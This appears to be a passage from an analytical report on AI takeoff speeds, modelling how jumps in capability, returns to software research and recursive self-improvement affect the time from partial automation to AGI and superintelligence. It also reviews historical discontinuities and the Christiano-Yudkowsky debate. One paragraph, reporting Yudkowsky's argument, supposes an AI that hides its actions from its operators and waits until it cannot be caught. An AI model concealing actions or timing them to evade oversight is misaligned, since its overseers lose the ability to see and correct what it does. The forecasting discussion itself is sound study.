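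A forecaster who learns that the measured trend includes jumps should therefore assign more probability to both a long takeoff and a short one. Average growth is the same as in the model without jumps, but the mean takeoff is slightly longer than eight years because a jump near the end often carries AI past the AGI requirement, and the excess doesn't shorten takeoff.

These figures assume that AI passes the 20% level through smooth progress. If jumps are part of the trend, they cover a fifth of the total distance over the long run, so about one takeoff in five would start with a jump past that level, leaving less distance to cover. Allowing for this lowers the median only slightly, to about 9.7 years.

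Rarer and larger jumps spread the results further. Suppose jumps of four OOMs come every 40 years, which adds the same 0.1 OOMs a year on average. If takeoff starts smoothly, it lasts ten years in 78% of cases and less than a year in 2.5%. With two-OOM jumps, a takeoff of under a year requires two jumps within twelve months, which has only about a 0.1% chance of happening.

Allowing for jumps raises the median only when they are rare enough that most takeoffs don't include one. If all progress came in two-OOM jumps, one every four years on average, long-run growth would again be half an OOM a year. After the jump that carried it past 20% of tasks, AI would need two more to reach AGI. The mean takeoff would still be eight years, but the median would be 6.7 years.

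This could affect Davidson's model, since any jumps in the historical data behind its growth rates would have raised them. One candidate is the change in the design of language models from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind most current systems. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's assessment of Davidson's work, uses measurements by Droppo and Elibol to estimate what the change was worth. Both designs make fewer errors as training compute grows, but transformers improve faster:

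equivalent LSTM compute ÷ C₀ = (transformer compute ÷ C₀)^1.18

Here C₀ is 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the amount of compute at which the two designs perform equally well. Under the formula, using the new design for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to increasing compute about tenfold, or by one OOM. The reviewer thinks it may be reasonable to expect algorithmic progress of about that size every five to ten years. One-OOM steps at that rate would add an average of 0.1 to 0.2 OOMs a year, at least as much as the jumps in the example.

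That doesn't make the transformer a substantial jump by the ten-year standard, since one OOM is only two years of progress at half an OOM a year. But the formula also implies that the same change of design would be worth more at larger scales, which favours faster takeoff. At 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson's central guess for AGI, it would be worth about 1,400 times as much compute, or three OOMs. The reviewer calculates that a forecaster who measured the change's value at today's scale would underestimate its value at AGI scale by a factor of about 150, and that with three such changes the error would grow to a factor of several million. These numbers are speculative because they extend a curve far beyond the runs it is based on.

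Davidson's cautious assumption about software growth, a doubling every 2.5 years, also gives his model some margin for past jumps. If the true doubling time was two years, jumps could have supplied a fifth of past software progress and the smooth remainder would still match his assumption. If it was one year, they could have supplied three-fifths. A forecast that directly extends the faster growth measured in 2025 has no such margin, so it is important to check how much of that growth came in a few large steps.

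### Whether everything else stays the same

A jump in the middle of takeoff might change how people behave. Davidson expects that developers and governments may become more worried about the risks once AI can do 20% of tasks, and may deliberately slow down. His probabilities don't include an unusually large effort to do so. A sudden jump seems more likely to provoke such an effort than steady progress would, and a long enough pause could add more time to takeoff than the jump had saved. But the jump might also attract investment and set off a race, which would shorten takeoff further.

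A jump would catch most firms unprepared. Davidson's measure counts what AI could readily automate, so this lack of preparation would lengthen takeoff only if it made the necessary work take more than a year. A jump would also leave less time to build chips for running the new AI, but on Davidson's best guesses this would rarely matter.

The stronger AI that follows a jump can also do more of the research on the next generation. This supports Davidson's conclusion, because the jump then speeds up the remaining progress as well as reducing how much is left.

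Another difficulty is that people seldom change their minds about jumps alone. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* sees a good chance that takeoff will be much faster and sooner than the model predicts, because a new algorithmic trick could take AI to human level within the decade. One such trick might be a successor to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If no such trick appears, the reviewer thinks takeoff could be slower than the model predicts, because Davidson may have underestimated the gap. In the reviewer's view, several of Davidson's estimates are better read as lower limits, and he should have given more weight to the largest instead of averaging them.

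The reviewer thus agrees with the reader that a world without jumps could have a slower takeoff than the model's, but because the gap may be wider than Davidson thought, not because jumps have been subtracted. This is consistent with Davidson's reply, since adding a jump to a gap of any given width still shortens takeoff.

### Why a narrower gap delays AGI

A change in the model can shorten takeoff but delay AGI if it narrows the gap without changing the compute needed for AGI.

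The *Takeoff speeds report* attributes the delay to weaker AI having less time to help with research. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. If the gap is wide, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs far less compute and arrives early, so it has years to improve algorithms, design chips and enlarge the economy that pays for training runs. If the gap is narrow, useful AI appears only shortly before AGI, and people have to make most of the progress towards AGI without it. According to the report, a faster takeoff therefore means more time until AGI.

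The effect is large because the model's code uses the AGI requirement and the gap to calculate the compute needed for every lower level of automation. A narrower gap therefore raises all of those lower requirements.

| Milestone | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| AI begins to automate tasks | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP |
| AI can do 6% of tasks, and investment speeds up | about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | about 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
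| AI can do 20% of tasks | 10³² FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| AGI | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |

With the narrower gap, the rise in investment doesn't begin until effective compute is more than 400 times higher. Research and spending on chips therefore stay at their slower pace for longer.

Davidson tried different inputs and found that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays AGI by about three years, so takeoff starts about five years later. In his comparison with Cotra's forecast, help from weaker systems brings AGI forward by about six years. He concluded that AGI would probably fail to arrive by 2060 only if it required a great deal of compute and the gap was also narrow.

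This trade-off depends on how the model links easy tasks to hard ones. If AI will soon be able to do 5% of tasks no matter how hard the last few are, a narrow gap between 20% and 100% would postpone the rise in investment by much less and would delay AGI by less.

The trade-off can also disappear if whatever slows takeoff slows AI research as well. For example, if AI is hard to fit into complicated work, takeoff would be slow because AI would struggle with the later tasks. The same difficulty would limit how much early AI could contribute to research on algorithms and chips, so AGI could arrive later too.

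When Davidson instead lowered the median compute requirement for training AGI to about 10³¹ FLOP, takeoff became shorter and AGI came earlier, with the median date in his 2023 forecast moving from 2043 to 2034. A fast takeoff may therefore go with early or late AGI, depending on whether AGI needs less compute or the AI before it needs more. The reviewer found the link between a narrower gap and later AGI counter-intuitive, and advised Davidson to point it out wherever it came up.

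### Whether a jump delays AGI too

A jump in effective compute doesn't cause this delay. Suppose researchers discover a much better algorithm when AI can already do 40% of tasks. The discovery doesn't change what weaker AI has already contributed, or when it did so. Effective compute then reaches the AGI requirement sooner, so takeoff is shorter and AGI arrives earlier.

The table compares this with a narrower gap. It starts from Davidson's best-guess run, in which takeoff lasts about five years, and counts years from when AI can do 20% of tasks in that run. The narrower-gap case uses his finding that shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. The jump in effective compute equals two years of progress, and the calculation ignores any later change in the growth rate.

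| Case | AI reaches 20% of tasks | AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess run | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 years |
| Narrower gap | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Jump in effective compute during takeoff | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
| AI stalls at 30% of tasks, then leaps to 100% at the usual requirement | Year 0 | Between years 5 and 12 | Between 5 and 12 years |

In the last row, a jump makes takeoff slower. AI reaches 30% of tasks on schedule but gets no further until effective compute reaches 10³⁶ FLOP, when it suddenly becomes able to do all of them. This 70-point rise is a very large jump by the AI Impacts formula if earlier progress was gradual. But effective compute still has to grow by four orders of magnitude, without the AI that could have done 50% or 75% of research tasks along the way. In the model, takeoff lasts about twelve years with no help from AI and about five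 with the usual amount, so in this case it takes somewhere between five and twelve years.

Davidson's conclusion fails here because the jump replaces gradual gains that would otherwise have come before it. Davidson is describing a different kind of jump when he writes that jumpy progress could produce a fast takeoff "even with a wide effective FLOP gap". He means that AI might cross much of the gap without first getting the compute that the model requires. Such a jump reduces the compute needed for AGI, so AGI comes earlier and takeoff is shorter.

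The effect of a jump in the share of tasks AI can do also depends on when it happens. If AI went from 25% of tasks to 80% soon after takeoff began, with the AGI requirement unchanged, researchers would have very capable AI help for nearly all of takeoff. Takeoff would be shorter than in the best-guess run, and AGI would come sooner.

In the table, a narrower gap gives people five more years to prepare before takeoff but two fewer during it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats time during takeoff as more valuable. One reason to agree, given in the *Takeoff speeds report*, is that safety research is likely to be most useful on AI that closely resembles the systems that will later be dangerous. A jump in effective compute during takeoff removes two years of preparation time during takeoff without adding any before it.

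## What a jump does when AI is speeding up its own research

In the previous section's simplest calculation, effective compute grew at a fixed rate, so a two-OOM jump saved four years wherever it fell inside the gap. But once AI does much of the research, a jump also speeds up the progress that follows it.

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Software can feed back faster than hardware, because a developer can use an improved model to develop its successor almost at once, while a chipmaker has to wait years for factories to make better chips. Most of the calculations below therefore hold the number of chips fixed and consider only software feedback,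 in which AI improves the algorithms used to make better AI.

### Returns to software research

Whether this feedback speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but four times the workforce finishes it in half the time. If *r* is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is ½, the workforce grows by only 41%, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

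The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation behind most of these models:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. The ratio λ/β is *r*.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% rise in A raises the output of new ideas by much less than 1% if the number of researchers stays the same. Steady progress in those industries therefore takes ever more researchers. AI is different because better software also supplies the researchers. With a fixed stock of chips C, the workforce is L = C × A. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows, the equation then becomes:

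dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means that *r* is greater than 1.

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which they approximate by the number of human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this method and concludes that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown. Davidson's historical figure for software corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates that include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

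Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates *r* at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It forecasts that software progress will become about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024 when AI first takes over the research, and gives about a 60% chance that progress will then accelerate further. Under this report's definitions, the initial speed-up is a change of pace rather than a jump.

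Even values of *r* modestly above 1 could have large effects. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stays between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slows research, the pace of progress will rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the estimates of *r* come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and nobody knows whether *r* will stay the same when AI does it.

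### Why an early jump can save more than a late one

If the growth rate depends only on A, the time it takes to get from one level to another is:

time from A₁ to A₂ = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₁ to A₂

Here f(A) is the growth in A per year at each level of A. A jump removes part of this integral, so it saves the time smooth growth would have taken to cover the same range of A.

Suppose A grows at 0.1 × A² a year. A takes 10 × (1 − 1/3) years to grow from 1 to 3, so a jump that triples A at the start saves about 6.7 years. Growing from 10 to 30 takes 10 × (1/10 − 1/30) years, so tripling A at that point saves only about 0.67 years.

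The table compares this with other growth equations. In every row, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

| Growth of A per year | Years from 1 to 100 without a jump | Years saved by tripling A at 1 | Years saved by tripling A at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × A² | 9.9 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 × A^1.17 (*r* = 1.2) | 32 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 × A (*r* = 1) | 46 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 × A^0.75 (*r* = 0.8) | 86 | 12.6 | 22 |

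When growth accelerates, an early jump saves more time than a late one because it skips the slow part. Under steady exponential growth, a threefold jump saves 11 years whenever it happens. A late jump saves more time if growth slows, since the slow part then comes last.

The top row is an extreme case. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, A² means that new ideas never get harder to find, but the published estimates of *r* imply that they do. At the median *r* of 1.2, the timing of a jump matters much less, because a tripling at 10 saves about two-thirds as much time as a tripling at 1.

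All these jumps multiply A by the same factor. If each jump instead adds the same amount to A, an early jump may save more time than a late one, even when growth is fading. With *r* at 0.8, adding two units saves 12.6 years when A is 1 but only 3.3 years when A is 10. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, because capability has no natural scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The choice of scale affects which early and late discoveries count as equally large, but not how much time a particular discovery saves.

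Accelerating growth also complicates the definition of a jump as a number of years of progress at the previous rate. In the A² example, A is growing at 10% a year when it equals 1, and tripling it at that rate would take 11 years, so on a logarithmic scale the jump passes the ten-year threshold for a substantial one. Yet it saves only 6.7 years, because growth would have sped up anyway. In a takeoff that would have lasted three years, even a ten-year jump could save at most three. When A is 10, a tripling is worth only 1.1 years at the current rate, far short of the threshold. Few leaps that come late in an accelerating takeoff would therefore count as substantial, however much they changed what AI could do.

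The lead a jump creates can keep growing even though the time saved stays the same. If A triples at the start of the A² example, it reaches 30 three years later instead of 1.4. The lead has grown from threefold to 21-fold, but A reaches every later level 6.7 years earlier than it would have without the jump. Under steady exponential growth, the lead would have stayed threefold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between improving an AI and benefiting from its research. If the feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder, small departures from the expected path grow over time, but the delay limits how fast. If the feedback is twice as strong as that rate and the delay is six months, a departure can at most double every six months. Progress can also be rapid below this threshold, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI has crossed it.

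### Whether a jump uses up easy discoveries

A jump might make later progress harder by using up easy discoveries. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Each discovery can happen only once, and each further improvement takes more research than the last.

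Growth may be slower after a jump, but in a model with only one variable, smooth growth would have slowed just as much by the time it reached the same level. The difficulty of research depends on A alone, so researchers at A = 3 face the same problems whether they got there by a jump or by years of work. With *r* at 0.8, A grows at 10% a year when it is at 1 and at 7.6% when it is at 3, and a jump from 1 to 3 skips the 12.6 years that smooth growth would have taken. As long as smooth growth never stops or reverses, skipping part of the path saves time and can't delay the endpoint.

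A jump could delay the endpoint only if it made later research less productive than it would normally be at the same level of A, which requires a second variable. In the A² example, reaching 100 takes 9.9 years without a jump and 3.2 years after a tripling at the start. Research after the jump would have to be about two-thirds less productive all the way to the endpoint before the jump caused any delay. This could happen if the discovery led researchers into methods that left little room for improvement.

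A jump could also open up new easy discoveries. Ord lists several possible ceilings on progress, including the limits of a particular kind of algorithm. Even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than another kind of system running on the same chips. If smooth progress levels off below the endpoint, takeoff can finish only with a jump to a different method.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

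The AI Futures Project's model measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. The next milestone after the Automated Coder is AI that matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

Much of this period may come after the end of takeoff as Davidson defines it. His best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, because AGI would make software research more than ten times faster and software was already doubling about once a year in 2023. A jump soon after AGI could therefore still shorten takeoff as Bostrom measures it.

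The central equation of the AI Futures Model is a version of Jones's:

growth of software = research taste × experiment throughput × software^(1−β)

Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the company gets done with its coders and chips. Once AI has automated coding, more coding labour adds less and less to throughput, because the chips available for experiments become the main limit. Further acceleration from software then depends mostly on research taste. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, left this later stage out of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which therefore forecasts when automation will arrive but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

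The AI Futures Project checks whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come faster than the last. The ratio of one doubling time to the one before is:

b = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Here *r* compares how fast taste improves with how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case *r* is about 0.79, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% it takes less than about 70% as long. Takeoff can still be fast when progress from taste alone would slow down, because the model also includes growth in compute. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year.

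Whether a later jump saves more or less time than an earlier one therefore varies between simulations. Suppose taste is the only source of growth and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, the fourth takes about four months, so a jump that skips it saves much less time than one that skips the first. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the fourth takes about 21 months, so skipping it saves more time than skipping the first.

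The equations produce no jumps. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, raises the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new AI paradigm changes the slope of progress. The same method could instead give each year some chance of a jump.

The project also discusses a sudden break on the way to automated coding. AI's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite. It could get there along a smooth curve or through what the project calls a "discontinuous phase shift". Nobody knows when such a shift would come, so the forecast probability that it has happened should still rise fairly smoothly with time. A smooth forecast may therefore be an average over many possible histories that each contain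 a sudden jump.

An infinite time horizon needn't mean a large jump in capability, either. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine reaches 100% reliability. An AI that never failed at one kind of task might still be unable to learn new skills the way people do.

### Progress in separate steps

Ord's equations can time progress between any two levels of capability. Besides the continuous version, there is one in which each AI system builds a successor:

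Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

"Generation time" is Ord's term for how long each trip round this loop takes. If it stays the same, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity by a finite date, because only finitely many improvements, however large, fit into a finite period. Capability could reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord considers this very unlikely, so the default becomes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

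In this model, every new generation is a small jump, and a larger jump can be represented as skipping several generations. If capability normally doubles every six months, an eightfold jump skips three generations and saves 18 months.

If better AI also shortens the generation time, earlier jumps save more time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over making computers faster, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so speed goes to infinity after four years. Skipping the first doubling saves two of those years, while skipping the third saves only six months.

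In practice, something would stop the generation time from shrinking. Chan and colleagues think the most important limit is probably training runs, which can take three months or more. In that case, Ord expects that capability might first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over the research, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

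The time a jump saves would change from phase to phase. In the first phase, while people do the research, a jump that multiplies capability by a given factor saves the same number of years whenever it happens. The saving shrinks as growth accelerates in the second phase, then stays constant at a lower level in the third. If AI does research 20 times faster than people, a jump that would have saved five years in the first phase saves three months in the third. The saving rises again near the ceiling, where smooth progress is slow.

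Ord's results also limit what anyone could learn from watching a jump. Whether capability will become infinite in a finite time depends on how research responds at every later level of capability, and measurements over a limited range can't settle that. Even several months of rising growth rates wouldn't be enough. Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month is faster than exponential, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability will still be finite at every future date.

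### Jumps in capability without jumps in efficiency

Tadepalli's model tests whether software feedback would keep accelerating progress indefinitely if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. It doesn't estimate how long takeoff would take between two milestones. The model uses the Jones equation above but replaces the number of researchers with total research output, which people and AI produce together.

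AI's effect on research output depends on its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own returns parameter, and lasting acceleration requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability does, developers have to spread the same supply of AI labour over more tasks.

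The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, the ratio of efficiency's growth rate (0.92 a year) to that of research staff (0.86 a year), both on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli calculates from the growth of AI's time horizon and the mix of short and long tasks in a set of software and research work. Both central estimates exceed 1, but both conditions hold in only 49% of Monte Carlo draws. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges are only meant to span the published evidence.

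These conditions depend on how fast efficiency and capability improve as technology advances, so a single jump in the overall level of technology doesn't affect whether they hold. It only moves progress further along the same path. But the model can also show what happens if only efficiency or only capability jumps. The table uses invented values in Tadepalli's formula for research output. At the start, AI can do half of all research tasks and supplies four times as much labour as the human researchers.

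| Jump | Research output (humans alone = 1) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | – |
| AI can do 90% of tasks instead of 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 times |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient | 5.1 | 1.5 times |
| Both | 35 | 10 times |

Raising the share of research tasks that AI can do from 50% to 90% increases research output by only about half on its own, because AI labour is too scarce to make full use of the new abilities. A tenfold gain in efficiency alone has a similarly small effect, because people still have to do half the tasks. The two changes together raise output tenfold.

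The time a jump saves may therefore depend on the kind of jump as well as when it happens. A new method that lets AI do many more research tasks but is expensive to run would speed up later progress much less than a cheap method that lets it do the same tasks.

The model always leaves some research tasks to people, so it does not cover a jump to full automation. In this framework, such a jump would remove the human bottleneck, and the supply of AI labour would then limit research output.

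## Reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI, and reasons not to

How much jumps should change a takeoff forecast depends on how likely they are and what effects they would have. The history of technology gives a starting estimate of their likelihood. People who expect a jump near AGI argue that intelligence is unlike most technologies, while sceptics argue that whatever kept earlier progress gradual will also keep AI progress gradual.

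### How often past technologies have jumped

Davidson's historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed to have brought sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each, they chose measures with enough historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each advance was, in 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

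| | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Robust jumps over 10 years | Robust jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

A robust jump is one that broke clearly with a well-established trend, which most of the 88 didn't.

The trends aren't a fair sample, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar technologies. They may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history, but this bias is smaller.

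The 53% is also a share of whole trends, some of which cover thousands of years, so it isn't the chance of a jump in any particular decade. On average, a trend had one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a three-year takeoff is 0.3%. Counting by data points gives a much higher figure, since 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. If AI set ten new records during takeoff, the chance of at least one such jump would be 13%. Neither conversion is clearly right. Using calendar time understates how much happens in a fast-moving field, while counting records ignores the time between them, which could be three months for AI models and thirty years for bridges.

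Jumps were also much more common in measures of a single product feature than in measures closer to what the product was for. Of 16 trends of the first kind, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump of more than ten years. Of six trends of the second kind, such as cotton ginned per person per day, only two did, and neither had a jump of more than a century. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform is more like the second kind, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in it, although six trends is a small sample.

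### What caused the largest jumps

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
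| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
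| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that one possible cause of a jump is gradual progress that has to pass a threshold, as happened with transatlantic flight. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners didn't average until about 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes then steadily gained speed and range, and by the time one could cross the Atlantic, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

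The ballistic missile is a similar case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it must first reach about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. The first missile to cross one was bound to be far faster than any plane, even though rockets had been improving gradually. Someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They also needed a critical mass of material to work, and developing them required a sharp increase in research spending.

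The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The size of its jump also depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. Warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and if ships in general were expected to follow the same curve, the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Whether a future advance in AI counts as a jump could likewise depend on how much acceleration people already expected.

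### Christiano's case for gradual progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would produce growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so it would already have transformed the world by the time the more intelligent one arrived.

Competition makes gradual progress more likely. Most technologies combine many small innovations, and a version that lacks a few of them usually still works fairly well. If many groups are working on the same problem, one of them will probably release that version instead of waiting for the missing innovations.

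AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds the economic argument that a jump in performance might not bring a jump in value for money. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since at first they were not clearly more cost-effective than other explosives.

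*Takeoff speeds report* accepts Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will come before a better one, but says this supports continuous progress rather than slow progress, because the gap between the two might be a year or a second.

### Yudkowsky's case against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very fast takeoff, answers the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of an online discussion. He agrees that every powerful AI will have a predecessor built from nearly the same technology, but he does not think this means the predecessor will have nearly the same effect.

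An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, it was almost ready to run but produced far less power than it did once the reaction began. The Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their first successful airplane. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little innovation to existing methods but still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

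These examples show that a small technical change can have a large effect, but they don't show how often this happens. Few people were working on flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, whereas many well-funded groups compete in AI. Davidson agrees that progress can be somewhat jumpy in a narrow application such as Go, but thinks it is smoother across games as a whole and smoother still across AI.

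Yudkowsky next argues that an AI's circumstances affect what it does. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, to avoid getting caught. One that was certain of hiding everything might act immediately. Similarly, AI that can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little while approval takes months. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until AI can get around such obstacles, and then to leave the trend abruptly.

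This would make AI's impact sudden without a jump in its capabilities. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about concealment and regulation without changing their estimate of the time from 20% of tasks to 100%.

He also expects AI to redesign itself, with each version better at redesigning than the last. That could make progress very fast, but models without jumps already include this kind of feedback. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his most detailed work on the subject, compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out just below a critical point and grows explosively just above it. Davidson thinks the comparison shows that a very quick transition is logically possible. To show that it is likely, someone would have to explain why the change is so abrupt in uranium and why AI should share that property.

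### The rise of humans over apes

Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. If a small change in brains produced such a large change in ability, a small change in AI might do the same.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are of little use because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Progress can be sudden in anything that nobody is trying to improve. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and the sharing of inventions, not to vastly greater individual intelligence.

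Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't select humans for building power stations either. It selected them for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. Since evolution can't have added many genes in the time available, he concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind adds many abilities at once. AI researchers might find a similar change, whatever they were trying to improve.

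The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests a different objection. An enlarged primate brain would probably overtake humans at almost everything at about the same size, within a factor of two, because its basic design is so similar to ours. AI has a different design, so it is likely to become useful in many fields before it overtakes people in all of them. The reviewer doesn't consider this conclusive, since an AI far ahead in enough fields might use those strengths to make up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

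The comparison with apes is therefore some evidence that a sudden gain in general ability is possible. It is weaker evidence that AI will make that gain as it goes from 20% of tasks to 100%, because AI's abilities don't have to develop in the same order as a primate's.

### A missing component

A machine missing one part may do nothing until someone adds that part. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, calls this "missing gears". It gives whole brain emulation, copying a brain's workings into a computer, as a likely example. A project that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the finished emulation's abilities.

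A related argument is that new technologies sometimes start at a high level. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, so aeroplane width started there rather than near zero. The first AGI might likewise begin with some important ability already well developed.

AI Impacts replies that this rarely happens with abilities people care about. If a new technology is important, people have usually been pursuing the same goal by other means, so its arrival should cause a jump in some older, broader measure. For instance, an AI with a revolutionary new ability would suddenly make it much easier to turn resources into profit. Jumps in such broad measures seem to be rare.

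The experience of the past few years also counts against the strongest form of the argument, in which AI doesn't work until a missing component is found. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so it works without whatever it still lacks. Adding a missing component might still make it much better.

### Thresholds of reliability and coherence

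Even if AI improves gradually, its usefulness might rise suddenly when it becomes reliable enough to work alone, or coherent enough to follow a plan for weeks without losing track. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. Then:

chance of finishing the job = (1 − error rate per step)¹⁰⁰

The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing |
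|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 61% |
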